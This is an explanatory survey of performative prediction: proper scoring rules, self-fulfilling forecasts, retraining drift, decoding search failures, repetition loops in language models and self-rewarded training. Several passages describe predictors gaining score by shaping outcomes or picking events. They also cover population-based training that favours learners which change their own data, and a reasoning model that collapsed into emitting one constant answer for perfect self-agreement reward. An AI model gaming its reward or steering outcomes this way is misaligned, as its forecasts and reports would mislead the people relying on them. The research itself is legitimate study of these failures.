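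In Chan's "drift" model, the event's probability moves a fraction α of the way towards the forecast. Suppose the probability starts at 0.7 and α is 0.25. Under the quadratic score with no audits, the expert does best by announcing 0.8, which raises the probability to 0.725. If audits carry an expected penalty of twice the square of the gap between the report and 0.7, the best report falls to 0.733. Making that penalty nine times as large lowers the best report to about 0.705.

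No finite audit penalty makes honesty exactly optimal unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1. The gain from shifting the outcome is proportional to the size of the lie, but the expected penalty depends partly on the square of the gap between the reported and honest predictions, so it is very small for a small lie. Chan proves this for every strictly proper scoring rule.

Chan's remedy is to pay the expert a fixed salary instead of scoring the forecasts. The audit is then the only part of the pay that depends on the report, so the expert does best by announcing p. This works in the model but requires an auditor who can tell how far the report was from p, and an auditor who knew p would have little need for the expert. Chan acknowledges that the audit assumes some knowledge of p, and adds that it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm.

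Chan's standard for an honest forecast is the probability before the forecast is announced, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues want a forecast that is accurate after people have heard it. In the drift model these are the same number, because announcing p leaves p unchanged. They differ in Chan's "reversion" model, where confident forecasts pull the event's probability back towards 0.5, as when supporters of a sure winner don't bother to vote. If a candidate has a 90% chance and the expert says so, the chance falls to about 64%. The salary and audit together reward the 90% forecast, although it is badly wrong by the time of the election. A forecast of about 78% would still be accurate after people heard it.

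Which standard to use depends on what the forecast is for. A campaign manager who wants to know how things stood before publication needs the 90% figure, while a voter who reads the forecast in a newspaper to learn who will win needs the 78% figure.

### Scoring the error alone

The bank's predictor gains by making the outcome more predictable, so another remedy is to remove predictability from the score. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes penalising only the estimated error, (p − q)². All three accurate forecasts for the bank would then get the same perfect score, and "a run is certain" would score slightly lower.

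Nobody can observe q directly. A single bank either suffers a run or doesn't, and one result isn't enough to tell a bad forecast from bad luck. But if the same forecast goes out for several similar banks whose customers react in the same way, the scorer can estimate q from the share that suffer runs. Suppose the predictor announces 0.5 for ten banks and nine of them suffer runs. The squared gap between 0.5 and 0.9 is 0.16. Part of any such gap is due to chance, so Boeken and colleagues' formula subtracts 0.01, leaving an estimated error of 0.15. On average the estimate equals the true error, even with only two banks.

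This removes the incentive to misreport and the preference for extreme fixed points, which no proper scoring rule for single outcomes can do. It does not determine which accurate forecast the predictor will choose. It also can't help with an event that happens only once, such as a particular election.

Another approach is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a jam on a road if drivers take it. The forecast can't change that chance as long as it affects jams only through drivers' choice of road. However, Boeken and colleagues show that the predictor can still mislead. If jams on route A are hard to predict, the predictor can falsely forecast a terrible jam there. Everyone then takes route B, where the predictor earns a high score for an accurate forecast, and nobody finds out that the forecast for route A was false.

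They also adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm, in which a publisher will print whichever of two novels a predictor rates higher. The first novel has a 50% chance of selling out and the second has a 25% chance. If the predictor is honest, the publisher prints the first, and the predictor's average quadratic score is 0.5. If it instead gives the first novel only a 20% chance, the publisher prints the second, and the predictor's average score rises to 0.625. The forecast for the second novel is accurate and is the only one that can be checked, but the publisher has printed the novel that was less likely to sell out. Boeken and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which ordinary scoring rules fail even though the forecast can't affect the conditional probabilities.

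The publisher could use a better reward, paying the predictor 1 if the printed book sells out and nothing otherwise, plus a small bonus for accuracy. If the bonus is worth at most 0.2, recommending the second novel earns the predictor at most 0.45 on average, while recommending the first earns at least 0.5. The predictor therefore recommends the first novel and reports its chances honestly to earn the bonus. This works only if the publisher knows that the two books' chances differ by more than the bonus. It also gives the predictor an incentive to increase sales, which is acceptable only if sales are what the publisher wants. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) avoids the conflict by scoring several predictors against one another.

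### When the predictor also chooses the event

The cases so far involve questions about a specified event. In an open-ended query, the predictor can also choose an event on which it is likely to score well, and this matters even when the predictor cannot influence the outcome.

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) examines websites where people compete to make accurate forecasts. Honest forecasts of unpredictable events score badly on average, so forecasters who want a good average should avoid such events. For example, someone with an average quadratic score of 0.82 should skip every question about an event whose probability is between 10% and 90%, even if they know the exact probability.

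A predictor that is scored on accuracy and can choose which event to predict would favour trivial predictions over self-fulfilling ones. It could get a perfect score by predicting that the sun will rise tomorrow, so it would have no reason to start a bank run by predicting one.

Requiring the prediction to be surprising changes this. Suppose the predictor must choose an event that outsiders give at most a 10% chance, and must announce a chance of at least 50%. The table compares three candidates, assuming the bank run meets the 10% limit.

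| Event | Best permitted report | Actual chance | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary event that outsiders rate correctly at 10% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The bank run | 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 |
| An eruption, with private seismograph readings | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.905 |

The predictor can no longer choose the sunrise. Without private information, it can do no better than 0.5 on ordinary events, so it will choose the bank run. A predictor that knows less about the world has more to gain from influencing the outcome.

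The limit on errors is also less reassuring when the predictor can choose which events to forecast. A small L keeps distortion small for a given event, but a predictor that chooses among thousands of events can look for one with a large L. If it finds a bank whose depositors would certainly panic on hearing that a run was certain, its forecast of a certain run will be exactly accurate and get a perfect score. An audit of past forecasts would then find no error, even though this forecast did more damage than the slightly inaccurate one.

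Some forecasting sites score each forecaster relative to the crowd, which also rewards surprise. Sempere and Lawsen note that this changes which questions are worth answering. A forecaster who knows that an event won't happen gains very little if the crowd already gives it only a 5% chance, and gains nothing by predicting that the sun will rise. But suppose the crowd gives a bank run a 10% chance, and the forecaster's announcement raises the chance to 94.6%. The crowd's average squared error is then about 0.77 and the forecaster's is 0.054. If the crowd's forecast was fixed before the announcement, the forecaster gets credit for foreseeing what the crowd missed.

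A designer might also try to encourage surprising forecasts by making the score count for more when an unlikely event happens. This distorts reports even when the forecaster can't influence the event. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) explains that multiplying a strictly proper score by a larger factor for one outcome than for the other makes it improper. If the quadratic score counts ten times as much when the event happens, a forecaster who believes the event has a 10% chance gets the highest expected score by reporting about 53%. Adding a fixed bonus when the event happens avoids this distortion, because the bonus doesn't depend on the report, but it gives a forecaster who can influence the event a further reason to bring it about.

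Influence over the outcome is welcome when forecasters are predicting their own behaviour. In *Predicting Own Action*, Oka, Todo and colleagues consider volunteers who collect data for a project and must say in advance what they will do, such as when they will photograph a particular place. The organiser wants to know when the photograph will arrive, and a proper score gives the volunteers a reason to keep to the time they announced.

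## How repeated prediction drifts towards self-fulfilling answers without any search

A predictor that calculates how its forecasts will change an outcome can raise its score by shaping that outcome. Most machine-learning systems don't do this. Engineers train them to match a record of past events, and the training doesn't account for the effects of forecasts. But if people act on the forecasts, the record gradually comes to include more outcomes that earlier forecasts helped cause. A predictor trained on that record can end up giving self-fulfilling answers without ever searching for them.

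### The parable and a reply

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a company whose machine learns to predict anything its customers ask about. The staff disagree about whether it will manipulate people. An intern points out that several forecasts may each come true if announced, so the machine must choose between them. A mathematician replies that the training only nudges each forecast towards what happened, which is different from planning to get a high score. Forecasts adjusted in this way might go round in circles and never settle on a self-consistent answer. An economist compares the training to a prediction market, where a trader can profit by causing an event that nobody else expected. Demski meant the ending to suggest that none of the characters had got it right.

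John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that such a machine wouldn't make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. A learning algorithm that gets data about itself looks for patterns in it as it would in any other data. Maxwell calls this dualism, and contrasts it with a stock analyst who thinks that a company's shares will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, the analyst realises that readers will sell the shares and make the forecast false, and so looks for a forecast that will still be true after people have read it. A machine that simply turns data into forecasts doesn't take this extra step. It also can't use its own forecast as data, because the forecast doesn't exist until the calculation is finished.

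Maxwell offered $100 for a clear account of how this machine could still go wrong. In the comments, Evan Hubinger argued that training favours simple models, and that a predictor that has to model itself would be simpler if it used the same machinery for that as for predicting. It would then no longer be a dualist. The two never agreed.

The prize went to a commenter called Bunthut, who argued that the machine doesn't need to recognise itself. Suppose it has learned that "the metal box on your desk" makes forecasts that come true, and you ask how likely your digital records are to survive for a century. Their survival depends on how hard you work to protect them, which depends on the box's forecast. So the machine works out which answers would come true if the box gave them, and gives one of those, without identifying itself as the box. In Bunthut's version, it has also learned that the box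 gives whichever of these answers leads to the most paperclips, and this rule also comes true because the machine follows it.

Lukas Finnveden's objection applies to much simpler machines. If the company trains its machine on a fixed set of old records and then stops, the machine's forecasts can't affect the data used to judge them. If the company instead publishes forecasts and trains the machine on what happens next, a forecast that came true because people read it counts as a success. The engineers might not think that this change in training was important. Maxwell had been thinking of the first kind of training, but accepted that the second could lead to fixed points.

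Demski added the everyday example of someone who often asks the machine what they are going to do, and tends to do whatever it predicts. This makes them slightly more predictable, so the machine learns which predictions work best as suggestions, and their behaviour becomes more regular still. The person and the machine reach a fixed point without either looking for one.

### Kosoy's model

Another commenter on John_Maxwell's post, Vanessa Kosoy, described this kind of feedback with a small model. On each round, the predictor names one of two outcomes, A or B. If it names A, A happens 99% of the time and B happens otherwise. If it names B, B always happens. The predictor ignores its own influence. It assumes that A has the same chance on every round, estimates that chance from the record, and names A with that probability.

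If the predictor names A on half of the rounds, A happens on 49.5% of all rounds. The predictor then lowers its estimate to 49.5% and names A that often, so A happens on about 49% of rounds. Each correction lowers the estimate further, and the outcomes match the estimate only when the predictor never names A. Kosoy concludes that the predictor will converge on always naming B, as long as its starting assumptions don't rule out any range of values for the chance of A.

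The drift is much faster if the predictor discards old data. In an idealised version, the predictor bases each new estimate only on the latest batch of rounds. Each cycle then multiplies the share of A by 0.99, so the share halves in about 69 cycles and falls to a tenth in about 229. But Kosoy's predictor learns by Bayesian updating, which gives old rounds as much weight as new ones. Each doubling of the record then lowers the expected share of A by only about 0.7%, so halving the share takes about a hundred doublings, far more data than any real system will see.

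The drift also does not depend on which outcome is better. If A is "this bank will have a quiet month" and B is "depositors will panic", and B is just one percentage point more reliable, the forgetful predictor will end up forecasting only panics, and they will all happen.

Kosoy compares three ways a predictor could answer. It could report the probability of every possible outcome, but something like a president's inauguration speech could take far too many forms. It could give the single most probable outcome, but this may be very atypical, because any particular speech is extremely improbable. Or it could sample, picking an outcome at random weighted by the estimated probabilities, which Kosoy considers the most sensible option for long outputs.

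Whether a predictor samples its answer or always names the likelier outcome matters even with only two outcomes. If it always names the likelier one and its estimate for A starts above one half, it will name A on every round, and A will happen 99% of the time. If its estimate starts below one half, it will name B on every round. With sampling, the effect of the starting estimate eventually disappears.

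### Where retraining leads

Predictors that publish probabilities can also drift. A bank that rates a loan applicant as risky charges more interest, which makes the applicant more likely to default. When the bank's model no longer fits the data, its staff retrain it on newer records, which include the effects of the old model's ratings. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, together with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, worked out in 2020 where this cycle leads.

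"Performative Prediction" calls a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. Such a model is not necessarily performatively optimal.

Their example is a biased coin, but the same mathematics applies to an exam. Suppose a group of pupils has a 70% chance of passing when the forecast is 50%, and teachers' encouragement adds two points to that chance for every ten points the forecast rises above 50%. A model trained on old records forecasts 70%, which raises the pass rate to 74%. Retraining gives forecasts of 74%, then 74.8%, then 74.96%, approaching 75%, which is stable. The forecast with the lowest squared error is about 83%, although only about 77% of pupils then pass. Retraining doesn't lead to this exaggerated forecast, because each step sets the forecast to the latest pass rate.

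Retraining is certain to converge if the data react weakly enough to the model. The theorem uses three numbers:

- **ε** limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- **γ** measures how sharply the loss, the penalty for errors, curves upwards around its lowest point.
- **β** limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change.

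If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. For a single public probability with squared error as the loss, β equals γ, so the condition only requires the reaction function's slope to stay below 1 in absolute value, as it does for the restaurant.

Retraining can fail if any of these conditions is missing. In one of the paper's examples, which has the same reaction function as the coast road, the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever. In another, the loss is a straight line instead of a curve, so the best model is always at one end of its range. Retraining can then jump back and forth between the ends even if the model influences the data only very weakly.

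When forecasts influence outcomes more strongly, retraining may still converge, but where it converges can depend on the first forecast. In the newspaper and bank run example, the accurate forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The reaction function's slope at 0.6 is about 1.2, so retraining moves forecasts away from that point. After fourteen rounds, a first forecast of 0.55 falls to about 0.11 and one of 0.65 rises to about 0.88, so the bank's future could depend on a first estimate that was little more than a guess.

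### Stable forecasts can be uninformative

When influence is weak and the loss curves sharply, stable and optimal models are close together. Otherwise, a stable model can be far from optimal, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021). In an extreme example from Perdomo, announcing a probability of up to 0.5 makes the event one percentage point more likely than announced, and announcing anything higher makes it one point less likely than announced. As on the coast road, a forecaster can pass coarse tests by choosing at random between 0.5 and a number just above it, but the squared error is then about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. Announcing 0 or 1 would reduce the error to 0.01, but only by making the event almost impossible or almost certain. The lower error therefore doesn't show that either forecast is better for the people affected.

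Perdomo's method for finding valid randomised forecasts also shows that a predictor needs to know little about its influence. One algorithm the method can use, K29, records its past errors, each calculated as the outcome minus the forecast. For each possible next forecast, it adds up these errors, giving more weight to those from similar cases and forecasts. It outputs 1 if the total at a forecast of 1 is zero or more, and 0 if the total at a forecast of 0 is zero or less. Otherwise, it looks for a forecast at which the total is zero, meaning that similar forecasts have been neither too high nor too low on balance.

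After n rounds, the final predictor picks at random from the n forecasting rules used in those rounds. It is approximately stable, even though it never estimates the reaction function. Most earlier convergence results required people to react smoothly, so they didn't cover cases such as school counsellors giving extra attention to every pupil whose forecast falls below a fixed threshold.

### Stopping the gradient

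The difference between stable and optimal forecasts can come down to one term in the training calculation. Many systems learn by gradient descent, which works out how the loss would change if the forecast moved slightly, and then moves the forecast in the direction that lowers the loss. For a forecast p, a reaction function f and squared error, the loss changes at the rate:

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p)

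Here f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function. The first term comes from the gap between the forecast and the event's actual probability. The second comes from the forecast's effect on how predictable the event is. "Stopping the gradient" through the outcome means leaving out the second term, as if the outcome did not depend on the forecast. Training then stops changing the forecast only at a fixed point, where p = f(p).

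Suppose the newspaper's forecast of a bank run is 0.9. The first term is zero and the second is about −0.51, so the full calculation pushes the forecast up towards 1. With the gradient stopped, the forecast stays at 0.9, but it would also stay at 0.1, and the calculation doesn't favour either. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* finds that several other procedures lead to or near fixed points, including prediction markets and no-regret learning, in which a learner does almost as well in the long run as the best single forecast in hindsight.

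Training on recorded outcomes stops the gradient automatically, because a recorded outcome doesn't change when the forecast does. This removes the reward for shaping the outcome, so some researchers propose it as a safety measure. But forecasts still influence outcomes, so the bank's forecast still drifts to 0.1 or 0.9 depending on where it starts, and Kosoy's predictor still ends up naming B, although its training never rewards it for causing B.

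### Training that rewards changing the data

Designers can also bring the reward back by accident. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built two simple tests for this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. In one, a predictor repeatedly guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one, the other becomes perfectly predictable on the next step, so the predictor can accept a larger error now in return for a smaller one later.

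Predictors with ordinary gradient training passed the test by guessing close to zero. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners together and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the predictors often failed. Each learner still used the same gradient calculation, but selection between learners favoured those that had made their own data easier to predict.

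In the other test, an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point on the next turn. The agent values only its immediate reward, so it should always defect. Agents with ordinary training did so, but population-based training often produced agents that cooperated. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, led to cooperation even without a population. In three of five runs, its agents cooperated on 80–90% of turns. An agent that has been cooperating usually plays against a cooperative previous move, so cooperating seems to bring a high reward immediately.

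The researchers' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so any change a learner makes benefits another learner instead. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It didn't work well in a more complicated simulation of a news service, where showing readers a story increases their interest in its topic, and readers who like the top story use the service more. Every recommender changed its audience, because the simulation made this unavoidable. Population-based training raised accuracy faster but also changed readers' interests more. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, it caused larger changes for the same accuracy. These results show that selecting for accuracy can add to the drift that a recommender already causes.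 Krueger and colleagues used a very simple network and invented readers, so the results don't show how large the effect is in real news feeds.

### How people react to repeated predictions

All of these models rely on assumptions about how people react to a forecast. Naito and Shirado measured some reactions in four experiments with 1,305 participants. Most of the experiments were based on the game with two boxes. In the one-round versions, players chose before they learned what the AI had predicted, and their choice couldn't change what was in the boxes, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more than taking only the second. When a random device determined the contents, 26% of players in one experiment and 15% in another took only the second box. When the experimenters said that an AI had predicted the player's choice, the shares were 41% and about 43%.

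Predictions from human experts also had this effect. In a third experiment, people considered imaginary situations, such as whether to attend another job interview when an employer has already predicted their decision. They chose the equivalent of taking only the second box in 11% of cases with no prediction, 27% with an AI's prediction and 37% with a human expert's.

In the five-round experiment described earlier, the accuracy of the AI's fixed, arbitrary predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because players it predicted would take both boxes increasingly did so. Players' average estimate of its accuracy stayed at about 58%, so growing trust in the AI doesn't seem to explain the rise.

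A simpler explanation is that players learned from finding the second box empty. The experiment had no group in which a random device left the box empty every time, so its results can't separate this learning from a response to the prediction itself. The rise may even reflect the AI's influence wearing off. In the "both boxes" group, the share of players taking only the second box fell to 31% by the last round, closer to the 15% in the earlier experiment with a random device.

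The experiment also involved no real predictor. Kosoy's model has a predictor adapting to people whose reactions stay the same, but here people adapted to unchanging predictions. If a company had retrained a predictor on these players after every round, the prediction "both boxes" would have become more accurate while "only the second box" stayed about as accurate as a coin toss. The predictor might then have drifted towards "both boxes", which leaves players with at most a dollar instead of three or four, though Naito and Shirado didn't test this.

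## Text generators that search for the most probable continuation

Forecasts of bank runs and traffic jams change outcomes through the people who hear them. A language model's output can affect what follows even if nobody reads it, because the model predicts each new word from text that includes the words it has already produced. Some openings make a particular continuation almost certain, and a search for the most probable text tends to find them.

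### Four ways to choose a text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, including a special token that ends the text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "The" has probability 0.2 as the first token, "bank" has 0.05 after "The", and "failed" has 0.1 after "The bank", then "The bank failed" has probability 0.001.

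Decoding turns these probabilities into a text. Suppose opening A has probability 0.6 and ten equally likely endings, so each text that starts with A has probability 0.06. Opening B has probability 0.1 and only one possible ending, so its text has probability 0.1. Thirty other openings each have probability 0.01.

| Method | How it chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | draws each token at random, according to its probability | B one time in ten, a text with opening A six times in ten |
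| Greedy choice | always takes the most probable next token | a text with opening A |
| Beam search | keeps the k most probable partial texts at each step | B, if k is 2 or more |
| Exact search | finds the most probable complete text | B |

The number k is the beam width, and a width of 1 is the same as greedy choice. All four rows use the same probabilities and differ only in the selection rule, as in the model of surprising forecasts. Exact search returns B, although the model would seldom start that way, because A's probability is split between ten endings and B's is not split.

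The most probable text can be very unusual. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a random draw almost never produces it. For example, if a coin lands heads 80% of the time, the most probable series of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but its chance is only about 1 in 5 billion. A typical series has about 80 heads. For a similar reason, Kosoy preferred sampling for long outputs.

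These texts differ from self-fulfilling forecasts in what their probabilities measure. If B reads "this bank will fail", its probability of 0.1 is the chance that the model produces that sentence, not the chance that the bank fails. Starting B makes the rest of the sentence probable under the model, but the sentence can affect the bank only if depositors read it.

### Empty translations and length bias

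With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible 20-token texts than atoms in the observable universe, so nobody can check them all. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, nevertheless found a translation model's most probable output with certainty. They started with the translation found by beam search, then explored alternatives token by token, dropping any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one. This is safe because each further token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so adding tokens can only make a partial translation less probable.

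They tried this on 2,169 English sentences with a model that translates into German. The table includes the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100.

| Method | Missed the most probable output | Empty outputs | BLEU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, width 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

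For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. Beam search worked well only because it usually failed to find the most probable output, and even a beam of width 100 missed it for about 54% of sentences. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) suggests that this failure may be fortunate, since beam search gets coherent text from models whose most probable output is often empty.

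The main cause is length bias. The probability of an empty translation is just the probability of the token that ends the text, while the probability of a full sentence is the product of many token probabilities. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2024) give an example in *MAP's not dead yet*, using a news sentence about a bomb in Thailand. Their model gave the empty translation a probability of about 1 in 2,700, "Four people died" about 1 in 10,000, and "In Thailand, four people died" about 1 in 32,000.

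Stahlberg and Byrne also ran exact search with limits on length. When they required each translation to be at least a quarter as long as the original, many results were still less than half as long. But when they fixed the length at that of the beam-search translation, exact search and beam search got the same BLEU score, 37.0, on the 48% of sentences for which the slower search finished. So finding a more probable translation did not lower the score once the search could no longer shorten it.

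Length bias isn't self-reinforcement, because an empty translation has no text that could make later text more probable. It would score just as well even if sentences had no influence on the ones that follow.

Yoshida and colleagues add that even a perfectly trained model's most probable output can be bad. Suppose a fraction ε of the training examples come from a set of ten bad texts, and the rest are good texts, all equally likely. If there are 20 good texts, as there might be for a short translation, each good text is more probable than each bad one as long as ε is below one third. But a scientific paper might have 2^100 acceptable abstracts. A bad text is then the most probable output even if only one training example in a trillion is bad, although sampling would almost never produce it. As with opening A, the probability of the good abstracts is split between an enormous number of texts.

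This explanation fits the results for larger models. For LLaMA, a general model with 7 billion parameters, the most probable reply was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions trained to follow instructions, it was empty for 16% and 7.7%. The prompts where LLaMA's most probable reply was not empty were mostly factual questions with a single answer, so the probability was split among few good replies.

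Search can also produce better text than sampling. In another of their examples, each word of a 100-word story has a one in ten chance of a spelling error. A sampled story contains ten errors on average, and only about 1 in 38,000 contains none. The most probable story has no errors, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than not.

### Wide beams and unlikely openings

Text B in the toy case also has a counterpart in real models. In *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, Cohen and Beck (2019) found that as they widened the beam in three text-generation tasks, the search returned more texts in which a very improbable early token led to a more probable continuation. These texts tended to be worse than less probable texts without this pattern.

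Cohen and Beck then stopped beam search from taking tokens that were far less probable than the best one at that step. With this rule, wider beams no longer lowered quality. In the toy case, such a rule could exclude B, because B's opening has a probability of 0.1 and A's has 0.6. The texts in the toy case can all be the same length, so this problem can arise without length bias.

Language model users today seldom run into these failures because they seldom search widely. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), sampling is now more common for open-ended text, and a beam width of 2 to 5 is usually enough for beam search. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, recommends beam search more for tasks like translation, where output length is fairly predictable, than for stories and dialogue. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual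 Machine Translation* (2026) reports that small beams usually improve on greedy choice, but that quality falls beyond a certain width.

More recent experiments search over whole reasoning steps instead of single tokens. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer 5,975 questions in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. At each step, the search generated several candidates and kept those with the best scores. One version scored candidates by the model's own confidence in the text, and the other used a separate model trained to recognise correct steps.

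| Model | Change in accuracy, own confidence | Change in accuracy, trained scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | about 0 | +3.4 points |
| Llama | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Mistral | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |

The table compares a beam width of 4 with no search. Dalal and colleagues explain the difference by the noise in the scores. If one correct step competes with many wrong ones, a wrong step may get the highest score by luck, and this becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows. Let Δ be the correct step's true advantage and σ the typical size of the noise. The largest number of candidates at which search should still help is about:

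1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²)

This is fewer than three candidates if the advantage equals the noise, and about 91 if the advantage is three times the noise. So a slightly better scorer can make a much wider search worthwhile.

This kind of failure can happen without length bias or self-reinforcement, because a high score can be a mistake. The results show that wide search can still harm fairly recent models when candidates are scored by the models' own confidence. They don't show whether it would harm much stronger models, or what happens at widths above 4, which were too expensive to test.

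### Repetition that reinforces itself

A loop can also start from an ordinary sentence, without the unlikely opening that Text B needs. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave a language model up to 100 copies of the same sentence in a row and recorded the probability of each further copy. They used 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random words. After a single copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. With more copies, the probability rose further and then levelled off.

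The effect was strongest for sentences that were already probable. Greedy choice tends to produce such sentences, so it is especially likely to get stuck repeating them. Only about 0.02% of sentences in the human-written Wikipedia articles used to train the model repeated the one before.

Some invented numbers show why a search for probable text would favour a loop. Suppose each new sentence has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and each repeat has a probability of 1 in 2. Ten different sentences then have a combined probability of 1 in 10^30, while one sentence written ten times has a probability of about 1 in 500,000. Both texts are ten sentences long, so length bias can't explain the difference.

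Xu and colleagues think sampling helps because it picks less probable sentences, which reinforce themselves less, and because it sometimes leaves a loop by chance. They also trained a model on artificially repeated sentences, with a penalty that taught it to make each copy less probable than the last. The penalty treats the probability of the previous copy as fixed, so training can't reduce the penalty by making that copy more probable. The model then repeated itself much less and was no worse at predicting ordinary text.

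Later experiments suggest that loops have more than one cause. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave a model from the Pythia family the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences and continued them by greedy choice, and the text became repetitive in 82% of cases. They then produced the same loops by showing the model the repeated passage twice and letting it continue. The model's confidence was high from the first repetition after ordinary text, but started low and rose quickly after the copied passage. The two kinds of loop also relied on partly different components of the network. Some components associated with copying became active in both cases, but they did so later after ordinary text, perhaps because the first few repetitions had triggered them.

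*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides more direct evidence of a cause inside the network. Certain internal features stay near zero in normal replies and rise sharply during endless repetition. Strengthening them made normal text more repetitive, and suppressing them reduced repetition in text prone to it. The features seem to represent repetition in general, not just the harmful kind.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the repetition comes from the training text. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared 17 models using a simple procedure that starts with two random tokens and repeatedly adds the most probable next token, given only the latest two. If the procedure reaches a token that keeps predicting itself, it stays there, much as retraining stays at an accurate forecast. In eight of the models, at least 30% of the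 starting pairs ended at such a fixed point, with one dominant end point.

The Pythia and GPT-Neo model families were trained on the same collection of text. In both, the procedure usually led to a line break. Pythia models then often produced only line breaks, while GPT-Neo models nearly always moved on to something else. So the training text alone doesn't determine whether a model gets stuck this way. Vera Zúñiga acknowledges that this can't refute earlier experiments in which changing the training text changed how much models repeated themselves. The procedure also reveals little about longer texts, because most of the fixed points disappeared in four of six models when it used the latest 16 tokens instead of two.

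### Loops in reasoning models

Repetition became less severe as ordinary models improved, but it returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested several open models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. It counted a response as a loop if the same passage appeared at least 20 times. With greedy choice, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of responses, and a related 32-billion-parameter model did in 37%.

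Models trained to imitate a larger model often looped far more than it did. One student looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for its teacher. A perfect copy would loop no more often than the original, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are an important cause of looping.

They show how this could happen with a small path-finding task. At a junction with five paths, the teacher takes the correct path 70% of the time and goes back to the start 30% of the time. A student that can't tell which path is correct gives each path 14% and going back 30%. If the student chooses greedily, always taking the most probable option, it goes back to the start every time. As in the toy case, one option is the most probable because the probability of the alternative is split.

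This loop can occur without self-reinforcement, but self-reinforcement makes it harder to leave. When Pipis and colleagues made 1 in 1,000 training examples an endless loop, the student's probability of going back rose towards 1 the longer it looped. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

In another version of the task, the student kept returning to the same wrong paths because small errors in its probabilities persisted from one visit to the next. Its second choice often persisted too, even though the student never took it when choosing greedily, so the student wasn't just copying its earlier choices.

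Making the sampling more random breaks most loops but doesn't correct what the model has learned. In the path-finding task, a student using random sampling still needed about 67 tokens on average, while a perfect learner needed about 25.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, collected 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long division and logical paradoxes. One small open reasoning model looped in 62% of its responses. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the strongest commercial models of 2025, looped in about 5% when reasoning at length, and never on the contest problems used for comparison. These rates are much higher than in ordinary use because the 700 problems were chosen for their tendency to cause loops.

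When a loop began, the model's uncertainty about the next token fell almost to zero. In loops made of sentences, the model often returned to the same few ideas in different words, starting many sentences with "But" or "Wait", before it began repeating itself exactly. Duan and colleagues used changes in the model's internal state during this earlier phase to predict loops before they appeared in the text.

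### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Decoding doesn't change a model's probabilities, but training can make an answer more probable next time. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, which requires knowing which answers are correct. Some researchers have instead tried rewarding whichever answer the model itself gives most often.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model answer each problem 32 times. They treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded every response that gave it. This worked well at first. On two of three sets of training problems, the model's best results on new problems were about as good as when it was trained with real answers, and roughly twice as good as before training.

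On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward rose sharply. The model had begun to produce almost random text followed by the same final answer for every problem, which earned a perfect reward because all 32 responses agreed. Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the collapse by stopping early, but they needed some problems with known answers to tell when to stop.

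*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a similar case in which the model's reasoning steps were correct but it then gave "0" as its final answer. Training had made it true that most of the model's answers would be 0, but 0 was still the wrong answer to the problem.

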